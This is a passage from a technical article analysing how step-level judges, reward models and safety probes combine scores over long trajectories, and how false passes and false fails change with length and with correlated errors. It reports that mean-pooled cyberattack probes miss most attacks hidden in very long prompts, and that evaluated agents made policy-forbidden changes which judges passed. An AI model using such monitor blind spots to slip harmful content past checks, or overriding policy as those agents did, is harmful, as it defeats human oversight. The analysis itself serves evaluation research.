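For example, suppose that only step 5 of 10 is bad, and that the judge reports the first step it flags. To name the right step, it must clear the first four steps and then catch the fifth, which it does 67% of the time with a = 1% and b = 30%. If the bad step is instead step 100 of 200, the judge must first clear 99 good steps, and it names the right step 26% of the time with the same a and b.

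*AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on agent runs. On the longest quarter of the runs in each dataset, accuracy at finding the first error dropped more than accuracy on individual steps. This fits the calculation, but because step accuracy also dropped, the assumption that a judge is equally accurate at every length was not quite true there.

Making a judge stricter reduces false passes but increases false fails. Zhou and colleagues changed a judge's strictness by adding a fixed vector to its internal states as it assessed each step. When they applied the change to every solution, the judge got better at finding errors but worse at approving correct solutions, or the reverse. In the notation here, a lower b came with a higher a. Each good step is another chance for a false fail, so a higher a does more harm in longer solutions, and a level of strictness that suits ten steps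 can be far too severe for 200.

The any-failure rule can also catch diffuse failures. If every step has a small fault and the judge flags each one 3% of the time, compared with 1% for a sound step, the false-pass rate over n steps is 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% at 10 steps, 22% at 50 and 0.2% at 200. But good trajectories also fail more often as they get longer, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. The gap between the failure rates of faulty and good trajectories is therefore 17 points at 10 steps, peaks at about 39 points near 54 steps, and falls to 13 at 200.

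### The drift of the product

The product gets smaller with every step that scores below 1. If a judge gives every good step 0.98, a flawless trajectory scores 0.82 at 10 steps, 0.36 at 50 and 0.02 at 200. With a pass threshold of 0.5, every flawless trajectory longer than 34 steps fails.

Adding random noise to the scores doesn't change this for long trajectories. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of the scores. The average of this sum falls in proportion to n, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The fall eventually outweighs the variation, so the false-fail rate approaches 100%. False passes go to zero, as under the any-failure rule, only because almost nothing passes.

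The drift is correct if 2% of the steps scored 0.98 are actually wrong, because a 200-step trajectory then has only about a 2% chance of being free of errors. It is a mistake if the judge gives sound steps 0.98 because it rarely gives anything a full 1. In that case, the product wrongly counts a separate 2% chance of error at each of the 200 steps.

*Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) describes the reverse of this problem in speech recognition. The system estimated whether a speech sound occurred in each short frame of a recording, then combined the estimates with the formula 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₙ), which is the product rule for suspicion scores. For one sound, the estimate was about 0.02 throughout a recording of 130 frames. The combined score was 0.93, which strongly indicated that the sound was present, although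 no single frame gave any real evidence of it.

The product rule can also score a long, sound solution below a short, flawed one. If each good step scores 0.98, one bad step at 0.20 lowers the product about as much as 79 extra good steps do. A 20-step solution with that one error scores 0.136, while a flawless 100-step solution scores 0.133.

Machine translation researchers ran into this problem long before anyone built PRMs. A translation system scores a sentence by the product of its word probabilities, so every extra word lowers the score. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) varied the number of partial translations that a Russian–English system kept as it searched for the best one. The output was 0.90 times the correct length when the system kept 10, but 0.31 times the correct length when it kept 1,000, with 37.3% of the translations empty.

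Murray and Chiang tried dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of words, which ranks sentences exactly as the geometric mean does. With 1,000 partial translations, this brought the length ratio to 1.02 and raised BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 3.7 to 25.3. They trace the original failure to the way these models assign probability word by word, so the multiplication was not the only cause. But best-of-N selection may have a similar problem, because a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain one that scores well mainly because it is short.

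The effect seems to be milder for PRMs on mathematics. Lightman and colleagues noted only a "slight bias" against solutions with more steps when they used the product. The candidates for each problem were probably too similar in length for the drift to matter much. Drift matters more with a fixed threshold, which applies to short and long trajectories alike.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) isolated the effect of length by deleting steps from solutions. If the other scores stay the same, deleting a step with score s divides the product by s, which raises the product whether or not the argument needed that step. For example, deleting the 0.7 from the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 raises the product by 43%, from 0.454 to 0.648, but raises the geometric mean by only 5%, from 0.821 to 0.865.

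Deleting a step raises the geometric mean only if that step's score was below the mean, and raises the minimum only if that step had the single lowest score. The last-step score changes only if the last step is deleted. However, a real PRM rescores the shortened solution, and it may give the remaining steps lower scores if it detects the gap.

Zheng tested pools of 32 solutions per problem with seven PRMs, some of them adapted from other kinds of reward model. One solution in each pool was replaced with a copy of a highly ranked solution, minus one step, and the PRM scored the copy afresh. The product changed its choice more often than the geometric mean for all seven PRMs on both sets of problems. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points. Compared with the minimum and the last step, the product changed its choice more often by an average of 10.1 and 12.7 points, respectively.

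The gap varied from 0.7 to 26.7 points across PRMs and problem sets. It was small for a recent PRM from Qwen, for which the product changed its choice on 12 of 397 grade-school problems and the geometric mean on 7. On competition problems, the product changed its choice on 17 of 302 and the geometric mean on 11. Chance could explain either difference. When the pools contained no edited solutions, both rules chose 447 correct answers out of 500 on the grade-school problems, and they chose 372 and 369 on the competition problems. The product is therefore sensitive to length, but this doesn't always reduce accuracy.

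### How the geometric mean dilutes a bad step

The geometric mean removes the drift but, like the ordinary mean, also reduces the effect of a single bad step. The table shows this effect when one step scores 0.20 and the others score 0.98.

| Steps | Product, all good | Product, one bad | Geometric mean, one bad | Mean, one bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
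| 200 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The bad step divides the product by 4.9 at every length, but it divides the geometric mean by only the n-th root of 4.9, which is 1.17 for ten steps and 1.008 for 200. At 200 steps, the geometric mean is hardly better than the ordinary mean at showing that something went wrong.

*Grounding the Score* uses the geometric mean partly because it is sensitive to any low-scoring step, so one catastrophic misreading of an image could give a whole solution a low score. This reason holds for short solutions but weakens as they get longer. If the bad step scores only 0.01, the geometric mean drops to 0.62 at 10 steps but is still 0.96 at 200. The small constant added to each score also limits how much one step can lower the result.

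The product also becomes less able to detect a single bad step as trajectories get longer, because that step lowers the sum of the logarithms by a fixed amount while the noise in the sum grows as √n. With a fixed threshold, however, the product tends to fail long, sound trajectories, while the geometric mean tends to pass long trajectories with one serious error.

### When the mean works and when it doesn't

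For the ordinary mean, the dilution is easy to calculate. Suppose that a bad step scores lower than a good one by d on average, and that each score has random noise with standard deviation σ. One bad step lowers the mean of n scores by d/n. The noise in the mean also shrinks, but only to σ/√n. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the gap between good and bad trajectories is therefore:

(d/n) ÷ (σ/√n) = d / (σ√n)

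If good steps score 0.9 on average, a bad step scores 0.2, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, then d/σ is 7. Under the mean rule, a trajectory with one bad step scores on average 2.2 standard deviations below a good one at 10 steps, but only 0.5 below at 200, where the two score distributions overlap heavily.

The opposite happens with a diffuse failure. If every step scores lower by a small amount δ, the mean falls by the full δ while its noise still shrinks with length, so the gap relative to the noise is δ√n/σ, which grows with length. The next table compares the two cases, with the bar set separately for each length so that 5% of good trajectories fail at every length.

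| Steps | Gap, one bad step | False passes, one bad step | Gap, every step 0.03 lower | False passes, every step 0.03 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 28% | 0.9 | 76% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 74% | 2.1 | 32% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 87% | 4.2 | 0.5% |

A drop of 0.03 in every step's score is much smaller than the noise in any one score, so nobody could detect it from single steps. Over 200 steps, the mean detects it almost every time. But when only one step is wrong and scores 0.2 instead of 0.9, the mean misses the error in 87% of trajectories, compared with 95% for a threshold that ignored the error altogether.

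Most faulty trajectories fall between these extremes. With m bad steps, the gap is m × d / (σ√n), which stays constant if m grows in proportion to √n. The mean therefore gets better with length if the number of errors grows in proportion to length, and worse if there is only one error regardless of length.

People often use the same bar for every length, which makes the results more extreme. With a bar at 0.8 and no noise, one bad step can pull the mean below the bar only if the trajectory has fewer than seven steps. As trajectories get longer, the mean of the good ones settles at 0.9, so both false fails and the chance of catching a single bad step disappear. A diffuse failure that lowers every step to 0.87 also passes, because 0.87 is above the bar. To catch that failure reliably, a fixed bar must lie between 0.87 and 0.9, so the developer has to know quite precisely what good trajectories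 normally score.

### The minimum depends on the kind of noise

The min rule gives the same verdicts as the any-failure rule, so the same formulas apply. But a and b depend on how the judge's scores vary, and the kind of variation matters more than the amount.

With Gaussian noise, large errors are extremely rare, so the lowest of n good scores falls very slowly as n grows. It is roughly σ × √(2 ln n) below their average, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, though this formula somewhat overstates the gap for trajectories of 10 to 500 steps. For good steps at 0.9 with noise of 0.1, the lowest score is on average 0.75 for 10 steps, 0.68 for 50, 0.63 for 200 and 0.60 for 500.

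A bad step at 0.2 is still easy to recognise in such a trajectory. With a bar at 0.5, a good step fails only if its score is four standard deviations too low, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The false-fail rate at 200 steps is then 0.6%, and the false-pass rate for one bad step is about 0.1%. But raising the bar to 0.6 increases the false-fail rate at 200 steps to 24%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the rate to 99%.

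Occasional gross mistakes by the judge can make the min rule fail most long trajectories, even when every step is good. Suppose the judge scores 99% of good steps as before but misunderstands the other 1% and gives them about 0.2. A trajectory of 200 good steps then has an 87% chance of containing at least one such mistake, which makes its minimum about the same as if it had a real error. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because trajectories with real errors would then pass too.

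Language-model judges do make gross mistakes. Zhou and colleagues examined cases in which Qwen3-8B rejected correct mathematical steps, and found that it had counted superficial matters of style as reasoning errors. Such a judge treats its objection as decisive, so its score is badly wrong rather than slightly off, and it may report the objection as confidently as a real error.

The mean is less affected by these mistakes, because scoring 1% of good steps at 0.2 lowers the average by only 0.007. The mistakes also add some noise, which reduces the gap caused by one bad step in 200 from 0.5 to 0.4 standard deviations. But that gap was already too small to be useful, so the mean's robustness does little to help find single-step failures.

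*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in one experiment. The team built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe gives a suspicion score to each token (a word or part of a word), and a rule combines these scores into one for the prompt. The team trained most of its probes only on short prompts, then tested them on short and very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

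A simple probe that averaged its scores missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. Its false alarm rate fell from 1.05% on short prompts to 0.5% on long ones. Some probes that used the maximum score, which corresponds to the minimum rule because the scores measure suspicion, missed none of the long attacks. But two of these raised false alarms on 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.9% and 1.1% of short ones.

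If the errors were independent, the first of those increases would require a long prompt to give the probe about 30 times as many chances to raise a false alarm as a short one, and the second would require about 150 times as many. Both figures are plausible for prompts of this length, but they don't prove that the errors were independent. Neighbouring tokens are closely related, and the long prompts also contained a lot of code that the short ones lacked. Still, the changes under both rules are in the directions the formulas predict.

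### One bad step or many?

The minimum is better at catching one very low step score, while the mean is better at catching a small drop across all steps. Suppose again that the noise is Gaussian, with 200 steps and a threshold for each rule that fails 5% of good trajectories. If one step scores 0.2, the mean passes 87% of the bad trajectories and the minimum passes almost none. If every step scores 0.03 too low, the mean passes 0.5% and the minimum passes 86%.

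Statisticians have studied this choice as a problem of detecting a few unusual values among many noisy ones. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares a test based on the largest value with the analysis of variance, which sums the squares of all the values. To detect one shifted value among n, the largest-value test needs a shift of about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, and the analysis of variance needs about n^(1/4).

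Among a million values, those shifts are about 5 and 32 standard deviations. For a single shifted value, the plain mean needs an even larger shift of about √n standard deviations, or 1,000 here. Among 200 values, the three figures are roughly 3, 4 and 14, so on trajectories of ordinary length the plain mean is clearly the worst and the other two are close.

When many values shift, adding up the squares becomes the better method. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that it is essentially optimal if at least about √n of the values have shifted, and that the largest value is the best test if no more than about n^(1/4) have. For 200 steps, these limits are about 14 and 4, but they are only a rough guide because the theory describes very large n. Between the two limits, higher criticism does better than either method. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes this test,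 which compares the number of extreme values with the number expected by chance.

Experiments on failure detection show a similar division. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored runs by how unusual a model's internal activations were at each step, and compared four combining rules on 13 datasets. The paper's chosen rule, the maximum, was best or tied for best on three datasets. The mean of the three most unusual steps did significantly better than the maximum on three datasets.

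The paper attributes the results to the type of failure. Combining several high scores helped on arithmetic, where a wrong answer mildly disturbed several steps. The maximum held up on agent tasks, where a single step at which the agent gave up dominated the run. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), which is about finding the steps responsible for a failure, similarly predicts that the maximum will suit scores with a sharp peak and the sum will suit more even scores.

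The last-step rule avoids these effects because it uses one score however long the trajectory is. But if that score reflects only the last step, the rule can catch a failure caused by one bad step only when that step is last. If the bad step is equally likely to be anywhere, that is the case for 1 in 10 such failures at 10 steps and 1 in 200 at 200 steps. The rule can do much better when the final score also reflects earlier steps, as it often does in practice.

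The table shows how each error rate changes as trajectories get longer, when judge errors are independent and the bar is fixed. For the mean and the geometric mean, it assumes that good trajectories score above the bar on average.

| Rule | False fails | False passes, single-step failure | False passes, diffuse failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-failure | Rise towards 100% | Fall towards 0%, through flags on good steps | Fall towards 0% |
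| Minimum, Gaussian noise | Rise slowly if the bar is far below the good scores | Fall very slightly | Fall slowly if each fault is small |
| Minimum, occasional gross mistakes | Rise towards 100% | Fall towards 0%, through mistakes on good steps | Fall towards 0% |
| Product | Rise towards 100% | Fall towards 0%, because of the drift | Fall towards 0% |
| Mean or geometric mean | Fall towards 0% | Rise towards 100% | Fall towards 0% if the faulty average is below the bar, otherwise rise towards 100% |
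| Last step, reflecting only itself | No change | Rise, as the bad step is less often the last | No change |

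## What changes when the judge's errors are linked across steps?

A judge that misreads the task at step 1 will probably still misread it at step 50. The independence formulas assume that errors at different steps are unrelated, so they are inaccurate when one misunderstanding affects many steps. At the same average error rates, linked errors make false fails less common in long trajectories and false passes more common in trajectories with several bad steps.

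### Why one judge's errors go together

A judge often works out its own answer to a problem and compares the solution with it. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studied judges of whole solutions and found that when they rejected correct solutions to hard problems, their own answer was wrong 39.1% of the time. A judge that checked each line of a solution against the same wrong answer could object to several correct lines.

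Missing context has a similar effect. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. In some runs, a second model had to approve each change to the database. This model saw only the first 800 characters of each message, and in one run the order's status came at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, the last four times on the grounds that the conversation did not confirm the order's status.

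An early verdict can also influence later ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score texts out of five. Some prompts included a note that called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the models gave scores that were lower on average, by up to 0.71 points, when they saw the note. The models were re-judging a single text rather than judging successive steps, but a judge that sees its verdict on step 3 while scoring step 4 is in a similar position.

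Some prompts link the step judgments by design. Under the prompt in *PRISM* (2026), the judge must assess each step independently, but must also mark a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step. This does no extra harm under the any-failure rule, but under the mean, one false alarm at step 3 of 20 could cause 18 low scores.

Finally, a judge may be strict with one trajectory and lenient with another because of its general impression of each. When a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities, psychologists call it a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in language models that scored several traits of the same essay, though no model showed more of it than the more susceptible of two human raters. A judge that is equally lenient with every trajectory has a high miss rate, but its errors aren't linked in this sense.

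### Fewer false fails in long trajectories

Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate still averages 1% per step, but is 0.1% on 90% of good trajectories and 9.1% on the other 10%, perhaps because those trajectories use an unfamiliar method. The table compares the false-fail rates under the any-failure rule.

| Steps | Independent errors, 1% everywhere | Linked errors, 1% on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
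| 50 | 39% | 14% |
| 200 | 87% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 45% |

At 200 steps, the judge fails nearly all of the unfamiliar trajectories and 18% of the others, or 26% overall. An unfamiliar trajectory of this length gets about 18 false alarms, but one is enough to fail it, so the rest don't change the verdict. Independent errors would spread those false alarms over many more trajectories.

This holds however the false-alarm rate a varies between trajectories. The chance that a good trajectory passes is the average of (1 − a)ⁿ over all trajectories, which is at least (1 − a)ⁿ computed at the average a. Linked errors therefore slow the growth of false fails, but they don't stop it unless some trajectories have a false-alarm rate of zero.

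Even a weak link between the judge's errors makes a large difference. In this example, the correlation between false alarms on any two steps is only about 0.07, on a scale from 0, when one error gives no information about the other, to 1, when they always occur together.

The verdicts also become more informative. With one bad step in 200 and a miss rate of 30% on every trajectory, the judge now fails 78% of bad trajectories and 26% of good ones, a difference of 52 points. With independent errors, the difference was 9 points.

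### A floor under false passes

Linked misses are more harmful. Suppose the judge misses 30% of bad steps on average, and a trajectory has five bad steps. If the misses are independent and the judge raises no false alarms, the trajectory passes with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose the judge misses every bad step in a fifth of bad trajectories, perhaps because it shares the agent's misunderstanding, and misses 12.5% of bad steps in the rest. The average miss rate is still 30%, since 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 30%. But the probability that the judge misses all five bad steps is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵, which is about 20%.

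| Bad steps | False passes, independent misses | False passes, linked misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 50 | nearly 0% | 20% |

The false-pass rate can't fall below the share of trajectories whose errors the judge can't detect, however many errors they contain, unless false alarms on good steps happen to fail some of them. When a trajectory has only one bad step, links between misses make no difference because there can be only one miss.

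Linked misses matter even when the judge catches some bad steps. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a system that accepts an answer only if repeated checks all approve it. The same algebra applies to different bad steps that share a miss rate. In one example, half the answers are initially wrong, the average miss rate is 30%, and the correlation between misses is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about twenty times as many as there would be if misses were independent. Each further check helps less because the remaining errors are increasingly ones the judge tends to miss.

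### The mean stops improving

Linked errors also weaken the main advantage of the mean, which is that noise averages out over many steps. If the correlation between the noise in any two scores is ρ, the standard deviation of the mean of n scores is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If each step's error has standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the mean score's error never falls below σ√ρ, however long the trajectory is. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.07, it is 0.027 at 200 steps, compared with 0.007 for independent errors.

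In the earlier example where every step scored 0.03 too low, only 0.5% of the faulty 200-step trajectories passed. With this small correlation, and the threshold reset to still fail 5% of good trajectories, about 71% pass. Longer trajectories would hardly help, since the figure levels off at about 70%. A slightly worse trajectory is hard to distinguish from one that the judge scored a little harshly throughout.

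### How strong are the links in practice?

No published study seems to have measured the correlation between one judge's errors on successive steps of a trajectory. The closest measurement is in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026). For each of 180 short science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer contained each of ten listed claims. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known.

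The average correlation between errors on two claims was 0.063. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with the 0.47 expected if errors were independent. Part of the excess arose because some claims were harder to judge than others, but allowing for this raised the expected variance only to 0.59. Three of the thirteen questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors.

The correlation is close to the 0.07 that cut false fails from 87% to 26% in the example above. But almost all of the judge's errors were wrong acceptances (it accepted 10.4% of absent claims and rejected only 0.1% of present ones), so the result is better evidence about linked misses than linked false alarms. A checklist also lacks the order of a trajectory, in which later steps build on earlier ones.

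Even knowing the exact correlation wouldn't be enough to predict the false-fail rate. Suppose the judge raises no false alarms on 88% of good trajectories and wrongly flags 8.3% of steps in the other 12%. The average rate and the correlation are the same as in the first example, but the false-fail rate at 200 steps is 12% instead of 26%. It is safer to measure what fraction of long, good trajectories get no flags and compare it with (1 − a)ⁿ.

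Researchers have more often measured how errors are linked between different judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. By the variance formula above, ten such judges give about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were more accurate, but their errors were more correlated, at 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

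*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result with nine models from seven families. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

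### What repeated calls can average away

Asking the same judge about the same step several times removes only the errors that vary from call to call. Suppose the judge raises false alarms on 1% of good steps, independently across steps, and a developer takes the majority of three calls on each step.

If the false alarms are random on every call, the majority vote reduces their rate to 0.03%, and the false-fail rate for 200 steps falls from 87% to 6%. If the judge wrongly flags the same steps every time, the false-fail rate stays at 87%. If about half of the false alarms are random and the rest recur on every call, the false-fail rate falls only to 64%.

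Some judges vary a lot between calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise from one call to the next. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judges at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. The steadiest still changed its verdict on 0.13% of items and the least steady on 5–10%, with much higher rates on close cases. Repeated calls may be worthwhile for a judge like the least steady one, but probably not for one like the steadiest.

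A majority vote also makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not it is right. If a judge passes a particular bad trajectory on 30% of calls, the majority of five calls passes it 16% of the time. If it passes the trajectory on 70% of calls, the majority passes it 84% of the time. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that extra calls can therefore increase or reduce a judge's overall bias.

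Using different models as judges doesn't necessarily prevent linked errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote would accept all of those answers.

### A judge that is consistent and wrong

In Im's tau2-bench study, GPT-4.1-mini judged the transcripts of 2,160 runs twice each, and its two verdicts agreed on 98.2% of runs. The judge read each run as a whole, so its errors came from the judgment itself and not from a rule for combining step scores.

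The judge strongly favoured passing runs. The benchmark's check of the final database failed 1,007 runs, and the judge passed 929 of them, or 92%. Of the 1,153 runs that the benchmark passed, the judge failed only 17.

People also labelled 120 of the runs. Im weighted these to represent the full set and estimated that in 58.4% of runs the judge agreed with the human verdict on whether the task was done correctly. False passes made up 39.9% of all runs and false fails 1.8%. Since people judged about 57% of runs correct, the judge passed roughly 92% of the bad runs and failed roughly 3% of the good ones.

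Calling the judge more times could hardly have changed this. Suppose that, on a given run, the judge gives its less common verdict with probability r, which is at most one half. Two independent calls disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at least r. So replacing a single call with a majority vote over unlimited calls would change at most about 2% of verdicts, while the judge disagreed with people on about 42% of runs.

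The judge was especially poor at noticing when an agent made a change that the airline's or shop's policy prohibited. In one run, an agent cancelled a reservation when it should have refused, and the judge passed the polite conversation. Human labelers confirmed 11 such changes, and the judge passed all of them. A simple program caught all 11 by checking for changes in tasks that called for none, though it required advance information about which tasks those were.

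Changing the question or adding information can sometimes remove a blind spot that repeated calls don't. In Mohammadi's tests, a judge was given every step of runs whose faults didn't affect the final reply. It flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than matching clean runs when the prompt was only about the reply, and 100 points more often when the prompt included instructions to check each step.

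Im's results were less encouraging. Giving GPT-4.1-mini the full policy document made little difference, and it still passed all 11 forbidden changes. Without the policy, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed and wrongly failed nearly equal shares of all runs, about 13% each, but it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged correct in every respect.

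## What has been measured as reasoning chains get longer?

In theory, a judge that scores every step should wrongly fail more good solutions as the solutions get longer. This is hard to test on reasoning problems because longer solutions usually belong to harder problems, so a judge's errors on them may come from the difficulty, the length or both. Most solutions in the published tests are also short, often under ten steps, so the tests are weak evidence about runs of 200 steps.

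### Four judges in fourteen subjects

The broadest comparison comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four types of judge:

- A discriminative ORM gives the whole solution one score.
- A discriminative PRM scores every step, and the lowest score counts.
- A generative ORM writes out a check of the solution, then answers yes or no to whether it is correct.
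- A generative PRM writes out a verdict on each step, stops at the first wrong one, and answers yes only if it found none.

The generative PRM therefore follows the any-failure rule. The generative ORM is also prompted to check the solution step by step, so the main difference between the two is how they combine their step judgments. One flagged step forces the generative PRM to fail the solution, while the generative ORM can discount that step.

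On mathematics, the discriminative PRM generally beat the discriminative ORM, as in earlier studies, and the generative judges did better still. The results were different on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. There, the discriminative ORM and PRM were about equally good, the generative PRM did poorly, and the generative ORM did best. The same pattern appeared with solutions from several other models.

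Lee and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to solution length. They sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by number of steps and calculated an F1 score for each judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, using a threshold of 0.5. This score is high only if the judge passes most of the right answers and few of the wrong ones. As the number of steps grew, both PRMs' scores worsened considerably relative to those of the ORMs.

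The team also tested whether length affects best-of-N selection. For each subject, they compared the average number of steps with each judge's gain over majority voting (picking the most common final answer).

| Judge | How it combines step judgments | Correlation between gain and length |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | Nothing to combine | 0.316 |
| Generative ORM | Left to the judge | 0.399 |
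| Discriminative PRM | Minimum | −0.058 |
| Generative PRM | Any-failure | −0.608 |

If each of the 14 subjects counts as one point, a correlation must be above about 0.53 or below about -0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation is that strong. The discriminative PRM's gain has almost no relation to length, so these correlations don't show that the minimum rule gets worse at choosing among longer solutions.

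### A theorem about growing error

Lee and colleagues also prove a theorem about length. Let f be the true chance that a solution is correct and f̂ the judge's estimate of it. A PRM that uses the product rule multiplies its step scores to get f̂, so the error in the logarithm is a sum over the n steps:

log f̂ − log f = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

Here δᵢ is the logarithm of the judge's score for step i minus the logarithm of the true probability. Suppose the random part of each δᵢ has a variance of at least σ², and the covariances between all pairs of steps add up to no less than −γn, where σ² is greater than 2γ. The second condition prevents errors at different steps from mostly cancelling out. Then the average squared error is at least

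(σ² − 2γ) × n

The proof uses the fact that the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. For a generative PRM that writes a single check, randomness in the writing adds at least τ² to the variance at each step, so the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2γ) × n. For an ORM, the squared error has an upper bound that doesn't contain n.

If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4 after 10 steps and about 4 after 200. With a correlation of 0.07 between every pair of steps, the squared error at 200 steps is about 15 times as large as with independent errors. Correlation therefore makes the product's error grow faster, although it slows the growth of false fails under the any-failure rule.

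The theorem correctly describes how errors add up, but it doesn't establish that ORMs are better for long solutions. The contrast between the two kinds of judge comes largely from the assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that the random part of an ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on length, and they don't show that the systematic part has one. An ORM could easily make larger errors when it reads 200 steps than when it reads ten.

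The bound assumes that the variance for a given solution is at least σ², but a trained discriminative PRM gives the same solution the same scores every time, so its variance is zero. The bound could still hold as an average over many retrained copies of the judge. It fits the generative PRM better, since that judge's written checks differ from one attempt to the next.

Another assumption keeps every probability slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithms stay finite. If no step's chance of being correct can exceed 0.99, a solution of 1,000 steps has at most a 0.004% chance of being right throughout. An ORM whose score can't fall below 0.01 would then overestimate that chance by a factor of more than 200. This factor would keep growing with length, so the ORM's error can't stay bounded at every length under these assumptions. The solutions in the experiments were far too short for this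 to matter.

The largest gap is between the theorem, which is about the product, and the experiments, where the discriminative PRM used the minimum. If the minimum score estimates how good the weakest step is, the error in its logarithm can't be larger than the largest single δᵢ, because the errors aren't summed. With independent Gaussian errors, the square of that largest error grows roughly with the logarithm of n. It would about double between 10 and 200 steps, while the theorem's bound for the product would grow twentyfold. The near-zero correlation for the discriminative PRM fits slow growth better than fast growth, though 14 subjects are too few to settle the question.

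A larger error in the logarithm doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, because a product that is far too low for every long solution can still rank solutions of equal length perfectly.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Lee and colleagues assume that a correct final step means every earlier step was correct, which lets them write the true chance of success as a product. Real solutions often break this assumption. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to mark the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions. Of these, 521 (15.3%) reached the right answer despite a wrong step.

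The team deliberately included equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the share among right answers is twice as high, at 31%. That share was 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% for the harder MATH problems, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH (both competition-level). The assumption therefore fails most often on the hardest problems, which also tend to have longer solutions.

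Lee and colleagues tested their judges on these 521 solutions, and the PRMs did particularly badly. Larger base models made the ORMs better and the PRMs worse. The team describes the solutions as recoveries from a mistake, and a judge that stops at the first error would miss the recovery.

But this test graded solutions by their final answer, so all 521 counted as good, and a judge that passed everything would have got a perfect score. If every step must be correct, the PRMs were right to fail them. Some of the solutions may not have recovered from an error, since a step can also count as wrong for making an unjustified claim that happens to be true. The distinction between the two standards matters more for agents, which can often undo a mistake.

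When the team replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions but kept the final step, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so their judgments also depended on the earlier steps.

### Other explanations for the PRMs' trouble with length

The generative PRM's poor results may come from its training data rather than its combining rule. Lee and colleagues trained both generative models on checks written by another language model. For the generative ORM, they kept a check if its final verdict was right. For the generative PRM, they kept a check only if its verdict on every step matched the labels, up to the first wrong step. This filter is itself an any-failure rule, and it removes mostly long examples. If each step verdict matched 95% of the time, independently, 77% of five-step checks would survive but only 36% of twenty-step checks.

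In the 14 subjects, this left the generative PRM with 94,156 training examples, too few of them long, while the generative ORM had 171,780. The team measured the mismatch between training and test lengths with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount the training lengths would have to shift to match the test lengths. It was 3.1 for the generative PRM and 0.5 for the generative ORM. On mathematics, where the generative PRM did well, its distance was 1.6 and the generative ORM's was 2.4.

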